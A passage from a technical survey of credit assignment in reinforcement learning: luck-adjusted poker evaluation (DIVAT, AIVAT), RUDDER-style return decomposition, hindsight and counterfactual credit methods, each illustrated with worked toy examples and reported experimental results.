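An earlier tool from the same research group compared each decision with what the player would have done with all the cards visible. It would have penalised Alfred for his last bet. Billings and Kan consider that standard absurd, since a player must act the same way whenever the visible information is the same. An engineer who examines an agent's failure with full knowledge of the environment can easily make the same mistake.

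Over many hands, the adjustment can greatly change the estimated difference in skill between two players. Billings and Kan ran a match of 100,000 games between a program that always calls and one that always raises, which are equally matched. One program won 0.026 small bets per game, which looked like a steady edge, but the difference was 0.0009 when measured with DIVAT. In a match of about 7,000 games between a human expert and a program, the human won 0.048 small bets per game, but by DIVAT's estimate less than a quarter of this came from better play.

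Billings and Kan generally trust the total for a hand more than the figures for each round, because a player may deliberately make a weak play early to induce a bigger error later. Skill and luck are not fully separable, because the cards determine which decisions a player faces, and strong hands are easier to play well. Similarly, an agent that happens never to meet a difficult state has easier decisions to make.

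Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues provided the theory behind DIVAT in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (2006). They start from the actual winnings and subtract a luck term for every chance event whose probabilities are known. The result is G − Σγᵗ⁺¹B, which rearranges the skill and luck identity and predates *Skill or Luck?* by some 18 years. They prove that this adjusted score is correct on average for any value function, because each luck term averages to zero by construction. A good value function makes the score less noisy. In a match between an expert and a program, it took about 800 hands to establish from raw winnings that the expert was better, and 100 from the adjusted score.

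*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) also subtracts the effect of a player's own random choices when its strategy is known. If a program bluffs with a certain hand 10% of the time, whether it bluffed on a particular occasion is noise in a measurement of how well it plays. In two-player no-limit hold'em, this reduced the standard deviation of the results by 68%, so an evaluator needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

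AIVAT here subtracts essentially the advantage of the chosen action, which *Skill or Luck?* calls skill. The two methods have different aims. An evaluator wants to know V(s₀), how well the agent does on average, while someone explaining an episode wants to know why its return differed from V(s₀). In the two-route example, removing only the coin's luck gives adjusted scores of 1 for the earned win, 0.5 for the lucky win and 0 for the loss. Removing the effect of the agent's random choices as well gives 0.5 for all three. Ideal luck adjustment of this kind would give every episode the same score, so the scores could not explain why any episode's return differed from V(s₀).

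AIVAT, which adjusts scores for luck, works very well for evaluation. The poker program in *DeepStack* (2017) won 492 thousandths of a big blind per game against professionals, and AIVAT lowered this only slightly, to 486. For Pluribus, a later program that played against five humans at a time, AIVAT changed the score from −70 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 88) to +48 (standard error 25).

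Evaluators now use AIVAT for language-model agents, which cost money to run for every hand. *PokerSkill* (2026) gives a price of $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands and estimates that 5,000 adjusted hands are as informative as 150,000 raw ones. That thirtyfold reduction in hands may be optimistic, since *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which describes the test platform *PokerSkill* used, gives a tenfold reduction. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) adds a rule for stopping a match once the evidence is sufficient.

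### Errors in the value function

All these calculations depend on V, but checking that skill and luck add up to the return won't reveal a bad V. If the analyst computes A and B from the same learned V, the intermediate values cancel in the sum, so errors in them only move credit around within the episode.

For example, suppose a value function was trained on few visits to the heads state on route B and estimates its value as 0.5 instead of 1, but is correct everywhere else. In the lucky win, the irrelevant action at step 3 then gets −0.25, the coin gets only +0.25, and the agent gets +0.5 for collecting its prize, where it had no choice. The total is still 0.5, so it doesn't reveal the error. A better check is whether the advantages in each state average to zero. At step 3 on route B they don't, because both actions get −0.25.

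Rare states are a particular problem when explaining single episodes. Zinkevich and colleagues prove a bound on how much errors in V can change the average adjusted score, with each error weighted by how often the situation occurs. An error of 0.5 in a situation that arises once in 10,000 episodes shifts the average by at most 0.0001. This is reassuring for an evaluator, but an explanation of the one episode in which the situation arose is still subject to the full error. Unusual failures are often the ones people most want explained, and they tend to pass through states on which the value function had little training.

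*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows that a poorly trained value function can make results noisier. Kim and Sandholm adjusted the results of the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played to remove only the luck of the cards, using a value function fitted to small samples of hands. The standard error rose from 88 for the raw results to 99. It fell to 75 when they gave less weight to hands on which the value function was uncertain. Someone with a single episode can't take a weighted average like this, but could use the same uncertainty estimates to see which steps have unreliable credit.

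Kim and Sandholm also fitted value functions to the same hands they were evaluating. One made all 14 players appear to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With others, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that each player had won, and also that the same player had lost. They conclude that evaluators must fix the value function before they see the data. The same precaution makes sense when explaining a failure, since an analyst who adjusts V after seeing the episode can move blame from one step to another without changing the total.

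## Return decomposition with RUDDER and other sequence models

Return decomposition uses finished episodes, whereas a value function estimates the return from the current state, before the episode ends. A neural network learns to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions, and each step then receives a share of the return according to how much it contributed to the prediction. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind.

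### From predictions to rewards for each step

RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. After each step t, the LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode from the part it has read so far. If gₜ is this prediction, the credit for step t is

hₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

Each step's credit is the change in the LSTM's prediction from the previous step. The first step has no previous step, so its credit is the first prediction itself. If the predicted chance of winning a chess game rises from 30% to 70% when the LSTM reads move 31, that move gets a credit of 0.4. The agent trains on these credits instead of waiting for the reward at the end. The credits add up to the last prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel.

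The LSTM learns mainly from its error at the end of each episode, when the return is easiest to predict. Errors at earlier steps count for less, but they train the LSTM to update its prediction as soon as an important event happens.

Credit assignment is harder when later states contain a record of earlier events. Suppose an agent picks up a key and later uses it to reach a treasure. The state usually shows whether the agent has the key, so an LSTM could predict the treasure from a late state and ignore the step where the agent took the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. To prevent it, they give the LSTM the changes between consecutive states. The key then appears only at the step where the agent takes it, so the LSTM has to store that step in memory to predict the treasure.

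A network without memory could also predict the return, but it would have to estimate it again from every state, and each fluctuation in its estimates would look like credit. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same until the network stores something new. Its errors at consecutive steps are also usually similar, so they largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

### Return equivalence and optimal redistribution

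Two versions of a task are strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every episode has the same expected return in both. They then have the same optimal policies, so even a poor redistribution of reward leaves the goal of training unchanged. But this condition is very weak for attribution, because moving the whole reward for every win in the two-route example to the irrelevant step 2 would satisfy it.

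An optimal redistribution meets a stricter condition: after every step, the expected sum of the redistributed rewards still to come is zero. The agent receives the expected consequences of an action immediately, so no later reward is predictable. For a task with a single reward at the end and no discounting, Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a redistribution based on consecutive pairs of states and actions is optimal exactly when the expected credit for step t is

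Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

Here Q is the action value in the original task. If the only reward is 1 for a win, this difference is the change in the probability of winning.

Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) splits the difference into two parts:

[Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the action at step t. The second is the luck term B from the skill and luck identity. It measures the luck of arriving in sₜ, because Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) is the average value of the states that could have followed the previous action. RUDDER's ideal credit therefore combines an action with the luck that came before it, whereas a TD error includes the luck that follows the action.

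In the two-route example, the first step's credit also includes the agent's expected return at the start, which is 0.5. Subtracting it makes the credit an ideal LSTM gives each step equal to that step's advantage. The steps of the earned win then get 0, 0 and 0.5. The steps of the lucky win all get 0, which leaves 0.5 of the return unexplained because the coin lands after the agent's last action and the result can't be predicted from any action.

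But suppose the coin lands just before step 3 and the agent sees heads before it acts. The predicted return now rises from 0.5 to 1 at step 3, so the redistributed rewards for the lucky win are 0, 0, 0.5. Step 3 gets the same credit as in the earned win, even though the action there still has no effect. A spike in the redistributed reward can therefore come from luck.

The luck part doesn't harm training because, on average, it depends only on the state and not on the action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the advantages are the same as in the original task. An analyst can use the same fact to examine a spike by changing only the action at that step. If the LSTM's prediction stays the same, the spike comes from arriving in the state. This check requires the LSTM to predict accurately for actions the agent didn't take.

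### What happens to the leftover error

The LSTM's last prediction rarely equals the actual return. RUDDER adds the difference as an extra reward right after the last step. The rewards then sum to the actual return, and an analyst can see from the extra reward how much of the return the LSTM did not attribute to any step.

In some experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead spread the leftover equally over all steps. In the original lucky win, where the coin lands last, each of the three steps would get an extra 0.167, so the coin's effect would look like a small contribution from every action, including the irrelevant one at step 2.

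Even a separate leftover may come from either randomness in the reward or a bad prediction. An ideal LSTM leaves 0.5 in the lucky win because of the coin. An LSTM that has learned only that agents win half the time also leaves 0.5 in the earned win, where chance played no part after the last action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two sources early in training.

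### Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

Subtracting consecutive predictions is only one way to divide a prediction among its inputs. Integrated gradients compares the actual input x with a baseline input x̃, and moves gradually from one to the other. The contribution of input i is

(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x̃ + u(x − x̃)) du

where F is the network's prediction and u runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions add up to the difference between the two predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and works backward through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

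For the lock with three dials, subtracting consecutive predictions gives the three correct settings credits of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, the same as the TD errors. If a network computes F = x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 for a correct dial and 0 for a wrong one, integrated gradients gives each dial one third, using all dials wrong as the baseline. This split seems fairer because the lock needed all three dials to be correct, but it depends on the choice of baseline.

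Integrated gradients also handles redundant inputs. Suppose an agent carries two keys and either one opens the door. Setting one key's input to zero leaves the prediction unchanged, so a method that tests inputs one at a time gives neither key any credit. If the network computes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, integrated gradients gives each key 0.5.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues nevertheless prefer to subtract predictions, because the other two methods use later parts of the episode to credit earlier steps, which makes the rewards noisier for training. This objection matters less when explaining a finished episode, whose outcome is already known. However, all three methods only divide up what the network computed, without checking whether it predicted the outcome from its causes.

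### The original experiments

In 2018, the main question was whether RUDDER could speed up learning when rewards came late. One artificial task, called The Choice, has a single important action at the start, followed by random transitions that add noise to the final reward. In Trace-Back, only the first two moves on a grid matter. Moving up and then right costs 50 at once and earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 at once and nothing later. These are the average numbers of episodes that each method needed:

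| Task and delay | RUDDER | Q-learning with traces | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Choice, 10 steps | 3,520 | 66,141 | 10,921 (learning from whole returns) |
| The Choice, 35 steps | 3,850 | 383,422 | 50,464 (learning from whole returns) |
| Trace-Back, 20 steps | about 1,050 to 1,160 | 186,874 | 35,852 (best reward-shaping method) |

Both tasks have known causes, so they could have served as tests of attribution, but these numbers measure only the speed of learning.

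Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and trained agents on 52 Atari games with three random seeds each. The final score was higher with RUDDER in 29 games and lower in the other 23. The gains were large in games with long delays, such as Bowling (from 56 to 192) and Seaquest (from 1,616 to 4,770). In Hero, the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068.

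Arjona-Medina and colleagues then examined which steps RUDDER had credited. In Bowling, it rewarded the actions that steered the ball toward the pins, long before the game awarded any points. In Venture, it rewarded entering a room with treasure. These explanations are plausible, but they come from a few selected episodes, and no one measured how often RUDDER credited the right step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the LSTM, including false rewards in Hero and explaining away in Double Dunk. The remedy for explaining away was incomplete in the Atari experiments because the LSTM saw the current frame as well as the change from the previous one.

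### Signs of success and causes of success

A model can accurately predict success from a sign that played no part in causing it. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at random at step 1, and the left button wins a prize at the end. At step 2, a lamp lights if the agent pressed the left button, but the lamp does not affect the prize. Pressing the left button raises the correct action value from 0.5 to 1, so all the credit belongs to step 1.

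Now suppose the buttons look almost identical in the recorded images, while the lamp is bright. The LSTM's prediction rises from 0.5 after step 1 to 1 after step 2, when the lamp is visible, so step 2 gets the credit of 0.5. This only delays the reward by one step in training, but it is wrong as an explanation because the agent would have won the prize even with a broken lamp.

Checking the accuracy of the LSTM's final prediction doesn't reveal the mistake. In the Atari experiments, RUDDER gives the redistributed reward more weight when this prediction is more accurate, and no weight when the error reaches 20% of the maximum. The LSTM that relies on the lamp passes this check because it predicts every outcome perfectly.

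The credit can also go to an irrelevant action. If the agent sees the lamp and always turns left when it is lit, but the recording omits the lamp, the turn becomes the first sign of success in the recording, so it gets the credit even if it has no effect on the prize.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe the contribution of a step as the information it adds about the outcome. This information has a causal meaning only if the LSTM's predictions are correct, its input includes everything that influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome, and the analyst separates the action's contribution from the luck of arriving in the state. The action's contribution is then its advantage, which is an average causal effect.

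Ferret describes RUDDER's rationale as a correlation between sharp rises in the expected return and important actions. Ferret also lists criteria that any credit method should meet, including that an action with no influence on the outcome should get no credit, and that actions leading to similar next states should get similar credit. When the coin lands before step 3, RUDDER's ideal credit is 0.5 for both pointless actions, which meets the second criterion but violates the first.

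### Decomposition by alignment, regression and equal shares

An LSTM needs many episodes to learn from, and successful ones may be rare. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM with a technique that biologists use to compare related proteins. It lines up a few successful demonstrations and builds a profile of the events they share. A step gets credit if it makes the episode so far match the profile better. This requires much less data. However, the lamp would also appear in every successful demonstration, so it would fit the profile as well as the button does.

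Another approach leaves out the sequence model and learns a number r̂(s,a) for each state and action. It chooses the numbers to minimise

E[(G − Σₜ r̂(sₜ,aₜ))²]

so that they add up to the return as closely as possible. *Direct Advantage Estimation* minimises a similar error, but it also requires the credits in each state to average to zero. Without that constraint, many solutions fit equally well. On route A of the two-route example, one solution gives 0, 0, 1 for the win and 0, 0, 0 for the loss. Another gives 0, 1, 0 for the win and 0, 1, −1 for the loss. Both say that action 1 at step 3 is worth 1 more than action 0, so the comparison between actions in the same state is meaningful. The absolute credit for a step is not.

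The simplest rule gives every step an equal share of the return, so each step of any win in the two-route example gets one third. IRCR builds on this rule by averaging the shares over all episodes that contain the same state and action. With enough episodes, the earned win gets 0.167, 0.167 and 0.333, the lucky win gets 0.167 at every step, and the loss gets 0.167, 0.167 and 0. Step 3 now stands out in the earned win and the loss, as it should. This works because IRCR compares episodes, but it would also favour an action that merely tends to occur in successful ones.

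Randomized return decomposition takes a random sample of steps from each episode and fits their combined credit, scaled up to the length of the episode, to the return. This saves computation when episodes are long. The method ranges from the averaged equal shares, with a sample of one step, to the full regression, with a sample of all steps.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, argue that RUDDER focuses on predicting the return and does too little to divide it among steps, while the regression methods don't account for the order of events. Their method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at a random point and trains a recurrent network to score both parts so that the scores add up to the return. A step's credit is the increase in the first part's score when that step is added, averaged over the histories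 that lead to the same state.

Lin and colleagues prove that this credit leads to a nearly optimal policy if the fit is close. Even so, a close fit doesn't determine a unique explanation. In the earned win, the network could give a score of 1 to every part containing step 3 and 0 to every other part. The scores would add up correctly at every cut, and step 3 would get all the credit. But in the task with the buttons and the lamp, the same solution would give all the credit to the final step, where the agent collects the prize, and none to the button.

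### Credit from attention weights

SECRET, which Ferret developed with three colleagues, uses a Transformer to predict each reward from the observations and actions that came before it. A Transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and its attention weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier step when it makes a prediction. SECRET treats these weights as the credit that earlier steps deserve for the reward.

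The method first learns from a fixed collection of episodes. For each state, it averages the future rewards that attention links back to that state, which gives a potential φ(s). A new agent then trains with the modified reward

r(s,a) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a penalty for moving to one with a lower potential. This form of reward shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. SECRET's main purpose was to transfer knowledge about credit to new tasks, and Ferret designed an environment called Triggers to study this transfer under controlled conditions.

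Ferret explains that attention should peak at steps that help predict the outcome, and that researchers take these peaks to indicate importance. The bright lamp is a problem here too, since a Transformer can predict the prize by attending to the lamp and ignoring the button. Attention weights also have no sign, so a large weight doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt.

Another problem is that attention weights add up to 1. In the lucky win, the Transformer has to distribute all its attention over the steps it can see, even if none of them produced the result. Ferret's framework has the same problem. It defines a "proper" credit function as one whose credits add up to 1 over an episode, so that each credit is the fraction of the outcome for which an action is responsible. If chance alone decided the outcome, a proper credit function must still give credit to at least one action that had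 no influence.

Temporal Value Transport, an earlier method that Ferret describes, uses an external memory in a similar way. When the agent retrieves a memory of an earlier step, that step gets credit in proportion to the retrieval weight. This shows which past events the agent recalled, but some of them may have had no effect on the result.

### A comparison on watch repair

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced RUDDER with the example of a pocket watch repairer deciding which watches are worth the cost of repair. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, turned this example into a simulation and used it to compare RUDDER with a method that looks for causal structure directly.

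The agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to repair it. For the next 50 steps, its actions have no effect. Two counters record random problems during transport. If the agent repaired the watch, it receives the sale price minus the transport costs at the end. Given the published costs and probabilities, a repair earns 3.5 on average for two of the brands and loses 1.5 for the other two.

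Single episodes vary much more than this. Each event on the second counter costs 7 and happens with probability 0.05 per step. These events alone give the profit a standard deviation of about 11. An ideal RUDDER would predict the return correctly and record each event as a drop of 6.65, the cost minus the 0.35 already expected for that step. The largest credits in an episode would therefore usually mark transport problems at steps where the agent could do nothing. They would explain why this sale went badly, but someone who read them as credit for actions would miss the only decision that mattered.

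Selvakumar's method, VCBM, counts how often each part of the state changes under each action. If a part's rates differ between actions by more than chance would explain, VCBM marks it as controlled by the agent. It then identifies the decisions that lead to controlled changes and averages the returns after each choice, ignoring differences in the random counters. In all 20 runs, VCBM correctly found that the agent controlled only whether the watch was repaired.

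VCBM needed 1,532 episodes on average to reach 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. Nineteen of VCBM's 20 runs took between 1,196 and 1,221 episodes, and the other took 7,757. Selvakumar found the difference between the methods statistically significant. The result is good evidence that a simple causal test can speed up learning when the state has a few clearly separated parts. The comparison measured only the agents' decisions, so it doesn't establish how often RUDDER credited the wrong step. VCBM estimates the average return for each choice, so it can't determine whether a repair caused the loss in a particular sale.

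Selvakumar also tried the idea on AppWorld, a benchmark in which language-model agents use simulated apps. Testing each part of the state is impractical there, so the program treats tool calls that change something as the important steps. Training with VCBM raised the success rate in the final measurement from 17 of 48 attempts (35.4%) to 22 of 48 (45.8%), but that is a difference of only five successes, with one run of each method. The program also weights the selected calls by how closely their returned text resembles the agent's last observation, so a decisive call that returned only a short confirmation could get very little credit.

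## Hindsight credit assignment and conditioning on what happened later

The methods so far start from an action and estimate what tends to follow it. Another approach starts from an outcome and estimates which actions tend to come before it. Suppose an agent picks up a key in 10% of all episodes, but in 100% of those where it later opens a door. Picking up the key is evidently relevant to opening the door. If the agent turns left at the start in half of all episodes, and also in half of those where it opens the door, turning left is probably irrelevant.

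Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned this comparison into a credit signal. A program learns the hindsight distribution h(a|s, outcome), the probability that the agent took action a in state s given what happened later. It compares h with the policy's probability for that action, π(a|s).

Hindsight credit assignment looks promising for explaining episodes because the hindsight probability h, unlike the advantage, depends on the result. The same move in the same position can therefore get different credit in a win and in a loss.

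### Two kinds of outcome

Bayes' rule connects the backward comparison to a forward one:

h(a|s, outcome) / π(a|s) = P(outcome|s,a) / P(outcome|s)

The ratio on the left is therefore the factor by which the action multiplied the probability of the outcome. It is 1/0.1 = 10 for the key and 1 for turning left.

Harutyunyan and colleagues use two kinds of outcome. In the state-conditioned form, the outcome is a later state s′ in which the agent receives a reward R. The credit for action a is

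(h(a|s,s′)/π(a|s) − 1)·R

An irrelevant action has a ratio of 1 and gets no credit. The program computes the ratio for every action available in s, including those the agent didn't take. An action's credit, summed over all later rewards and averaged over all episodes that pass through s, equals its advantage, apart from any immediate reward.

In the return-conditioned form, the outcome is the return Z from that step onward. The credit for the action the agent took is

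(1 − π(a|s)/h(a|s,Z))·Z

To see that this also averages to the advantage, note that π/h equals P(Z|s)/P(Z|s,a) by Bayes' rule. Among the episodes in which the agent took a, each return z occurs with probability P(z|s,a), so the average credit is

Σ P(z|s,a)·z − Σ P(z|s,a)·[P(z|s)/P(z|s,a)]·z

The first sum is Q(s,a). In the second, P(z|s,a) cancels and leaves Σ P(z|s)·z, which is V(s). The difference is A(s,a).

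The cancellation only works if every return that can occur from s has some chance of following a. Otherwise the second sum skips the returns that never follow a, and no longer adds up to V(s). Harutyunyan and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Meulemans, Schug and colleagues show in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023) how easily it fails. In their example, an agent has two options. It chooses the first with probability 2/3 and gets a reward of 1, or chooses the second with probability 1/3 and gets a reward of −2. The correct advantages are 1 and −2, but the formula gives 1/3 and −4/3, even with a perfect h.

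### Blame depends on the reward's zero point

In the two-route example, return-conditioned hindsight handles both wins well. Half of all wins come by route A, so h equals π at step 1 and the credit is 0. The same is true at step 2. At step 3 on route A, every win follows action 1, so h is 1 and the credit is (1 − 0.5)·1 = 0.5. At step 3 on route B, half of the wins follow each action, so the credit is 0. Over the three steps, the earned win gets credits of 0, 0 and 0.5, and the lucky win gets 0 at every step.

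Every loss on route A follows action 0, so h is again 1 and the factor in brackets is again 0.5. But a loss returns 0, so the formula gives 0.5·0 = 0 and no step gets any blame. If a loss returns −1 instead, the same formula gives −0.5 at step 3.

Steps 1 and 2 get 0 under any choice of rewards. Here is what happens at step 3 on route A:

| Reward for a win | Reward for a loss | Credit in the earned win | Credit in the loss | Correct advantages |
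|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 and −1 |
| 11 | 10 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |

Adding 10 to every result doesn't change how the agent should play, but it gives the losing move large positive credit. The table also shows the effect of the failed assumption. Action 0 is bad only because it gives up a win, and the formula leaves that win out because the win never follows action 0.

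*Hindsight-DICE* (2023) gives the usual interpretation of the ratio π/h. If the ratio is below 1, the action made the return more plausible and its advantage goes up. If it is above 1, the advantage goes down. The advantage moves in these directions only when the return is positive. With a return of −1, an action that made the return more plausible correctly gets a lower advantage.

Satisfying the assumption makes the average credit correct, but the credit in a single episode can still mislead. Suppose route A is slightly unreliable, so that action 1 wins 90% of the time and action 0 wins 10%. Winning pays 1 and losing pays 0. Either result can now follow either action, and the average credit is correct, at 0.4 for action 1 and −0.4 for action 0. But an episode in which the agent plays 0 and loses still gets 0. The negative credit for action 0 comes entirely from the rare episodes in which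 it wins, each of which gets (1 − 0.5/0.1)·1 = −4. Someone using these numbers to find mistakes would therefore flag action 0 only in the episodes it won.

An analyst could measure returns relative to the average result, 0.5, instead of 0. In the original example, step 3 would then get 0.25 in the earned win and −0.25 in the loss, which at least have the right signs. A safer choice is to leave out the return and report the ratio h/π, which doesn't depend on the rewards. On route A, for example, action 0 is twice as common among losses as overall, so its ratio there is 2.

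### Learning the hindsight distribution

Learning h is a classification problem, like labeling images. Given a state and what happened later, the program predicts which action the agent took. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) consider this a main attraction in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, since methods for training classifiers are well developed.

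Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both forms on three small tasks, with 100 runs each. In Shortcut, the agent walks along a chain of states toward a goal and can jump straight to it from any state. Each step gives a reward of −1. The state-conditioned form learned to jump sooner than a standard policy-gradient method. They also compared the estimated advantage of jumping with its exact value. When the agent rarely jumped, the standard estimate from 1,000 episodes was poor, and the hindsight estimate was more accurate. This comparison is better evidence for attribution than a learning curve, though it still concerns an average effect.

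In Delayed Effect, the first action determines the final reward, and the steps in between add random rewards. The state-conditioned form performed best under this noise. The return-conditioned form did no better than the standard method because the return includes the noise, so this form also had to learn the noise's distribution.

The last task was a single choice between two actions with average rewards of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Each action usually led to its own state, but sometimes to the other one's. Both forms beat the standard method when the agent could tell the states apart, but the state-conditioned form stopped working when it couldn't. The same failure occurs in the two-route example if the reward arrives in an end state that looks the same after a win and a loss. The end state then gives no information about the earlier actions, so h equals π and every step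 of every episode gets 0 credit.

Schubert found that in harder versions of these tasks, the learned h lags behind the correct h, which depends on the policy and so keeps changing during training. With a perfect h, state-conditioned hindsight clearly beat the standard method on every task. Extra training on episodes from a different policy could make h worse. Using the current policy as a starting point for h, as Alipov and colleagues had proposed, helped h track the policy's changes.

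Someone explaining a finished agent can avoid this lag by freezing the policy and collecting as many episodes as needed. But deterministic agents are still a problem, as they are for advantages, because h and π are both 1 for the action taken, so no action gets any credit.

### COCOA and the choice of outcome

Meulemans and colleagues generalise the state-conditioned form in a method called Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, or COCOA. It uses a contribution coefficient for each action and each rewarding outcome u:

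w(s,a,u) = P(u|s,a)/P(u|s) − 1

A coefficient of 1 means the action doubled the outcome's probability compared with the policy's usual behaviour, and −1 means the outcome cannot follow the action. By Bayes' rule, w also equals h/π − 1, so a program can learn it from a classifier, as before. COCOA then multiplies the coefficient by the reward.

What matters is how to describe u. A description can be too vague, like the uninformative end state, but it can also be too detailed. Imagine an end state that contains a complete record of the episode. Anyone can read off every action from it, so h is 1 for each action the agent took. These are the coefficients in the two-route example, before multiplying by the reward:

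| Description of the outcome | Earned win | Lucky win | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode ended | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The agent won, or lost | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Complete record of the episode | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Only conditioning on the description of the result identifies the right step. In the loss, the coefficient of 1 means that action 0 doubled the probability of losing. Conditioning on the complete record also gives credit to the irrelevant step 2, because exactly this record could not exist without it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that state-conditioned hindsight is then equivalent to REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method that credits every action with all the rewards that follow it.

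They argue that many realistic tasks come close to this extreme because a detailed state nearly always retains some trace of earlier actions. In their example, a musician learns both violin and keyboard. A small change in finger position alters the pitch of a violin string but hardly matters on a keyboard, as long as the finger hits the right key. Hindsight that conditions on the exact finger position would give the same high credit on both instruments.

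COCOA's simplest version therefore uses the reward itself as the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for a task with one decision at the start and one reward at the end, this gives the least noisy updates of any valid description of the outcome. However, two unrelated events may give the same reward, and this version can't distinguish them. A second version learns features of the object that produced the reward, so it can distinguish an apple from a treasure of equal value.

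The main experiment used a one-dimensional corridor. The agent can pick up a key at the start, collects apples of varying value along the way, and needs the key to open a door to a treasure at the end. With 100 steps between the key and the door, Meulemans and colleagues first gave each method exactly computed coefficients or values. COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a method with perfect action values. State-conditioned and return-conditioned hindsight did barely better than REINFORCE, and none of the three learned to pick up the key reliably. When neural networks had to estimate the coefficients and values, COCOA learned faster than all the other methods over 30 runs.

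COCOA did so well because it assigns credit for each reward separately, which also matters for explanation. State-conditioned hindsight credits the key for every apple because the state shows whether the agent has the key, while COCOA gives the key a coefficient of zero for apples. In another task, the agent made choices in five different contexts and got the reward for each one later. COCOA's learned coefficients linked rewards mainly to choices in the same context, whereas state-conditioned hindsight mixed the contexts up. Since the rewards depended only on choices in the same context, this is a direct check that COCOA found the right connections, though in a simple setting.

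In a further test, the treasure abruptly became harmful after 60,000 episodes. The version with learned features adapted almost at once because its coefficients were still correct. The key still led to the treasure, and only the treasure's value had changed. An explanation is more useful if it separates whether a step led to an outcome from how valuable that outcome was, but return-conditioned credit merges the two into one number.

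### A baseline that includes later information

The return depends on many things besides the action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers and plays badly. Her team wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. An ordinary baseline predicts a 50% chance of winning, since nobody knew how good Megan was, so Alice's mistakes get credit for the win. Megan's skill is known after the game, and Alice didn't cause it. A baseline that includes Megan's skill would predict a win and give Alice's play almost no credit.

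Counterfactual Credit Assignment, or CCA, uses the credit

G − V(s,Φ)

where Φ is information from later in the episode and V(s,Φ) is the average return from state s given that information. The condition is that Φ must be independent of the action, given the state. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the average update then stays correct and that the credit is no noisier than with an ordinary baseline. Adding a constant to every return changes G and V(s,Φ) equally, so the zero point has no effect.

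In the two-route example, suppose the coin is flipped in every episode but matters only on route B. If it lands heads, route B always wins and route A wins half the time, so the baseline at step 1 is 0.75. In the lucky win, step 1 gets credit of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. At step 3 on route B, the baseline is already 1, so the credit is 0.

The +0.25 is a reasonable causal claim, since route B was the better choice given heads. But it would be unreasonable to praise the agent for that choice, because it couldn't have known how the coin would land. For the same reason, Billings and Kan objected to judging poker players with all the cards visible. Choosing route B gets −0.25 when the coin lands tails, so the average is 0, which is the correct advantage.

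Including only the coin in Φ does not give sensible credit in the other episodes. Φ can also include later actions, because Mesnard and colleagues treat them as chance when assigning credit to an earlier action. The following table assumes that the coin landed heads in all three episodes and that the agent played 1 at step 3 of the lucky win.

| Information in the baseline | Earned win | Lucky win | Loss |
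|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | −0.75, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Coin and later actions | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0, −0.5 |

Conditioning on the coin alone gives step 2 of the earned win as much credit as step 3. Conditioning on the later actions as well removes this error, and the loss now has two causes. The agent would have won by taking route B, since the coin showed heads and the agent was going to play 0. The choice of route therefore counts as a mistake, but only because the calculation includes what the agent did later.

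The condition on Φ is easy to violate. If the coin toss happens only on route B, then a recorded toss shows that the agent took route B. A baseline that conditions on a recorded heads is 1 at step 1, so the choice of route gets no credit, even though it could have affected the outcome.

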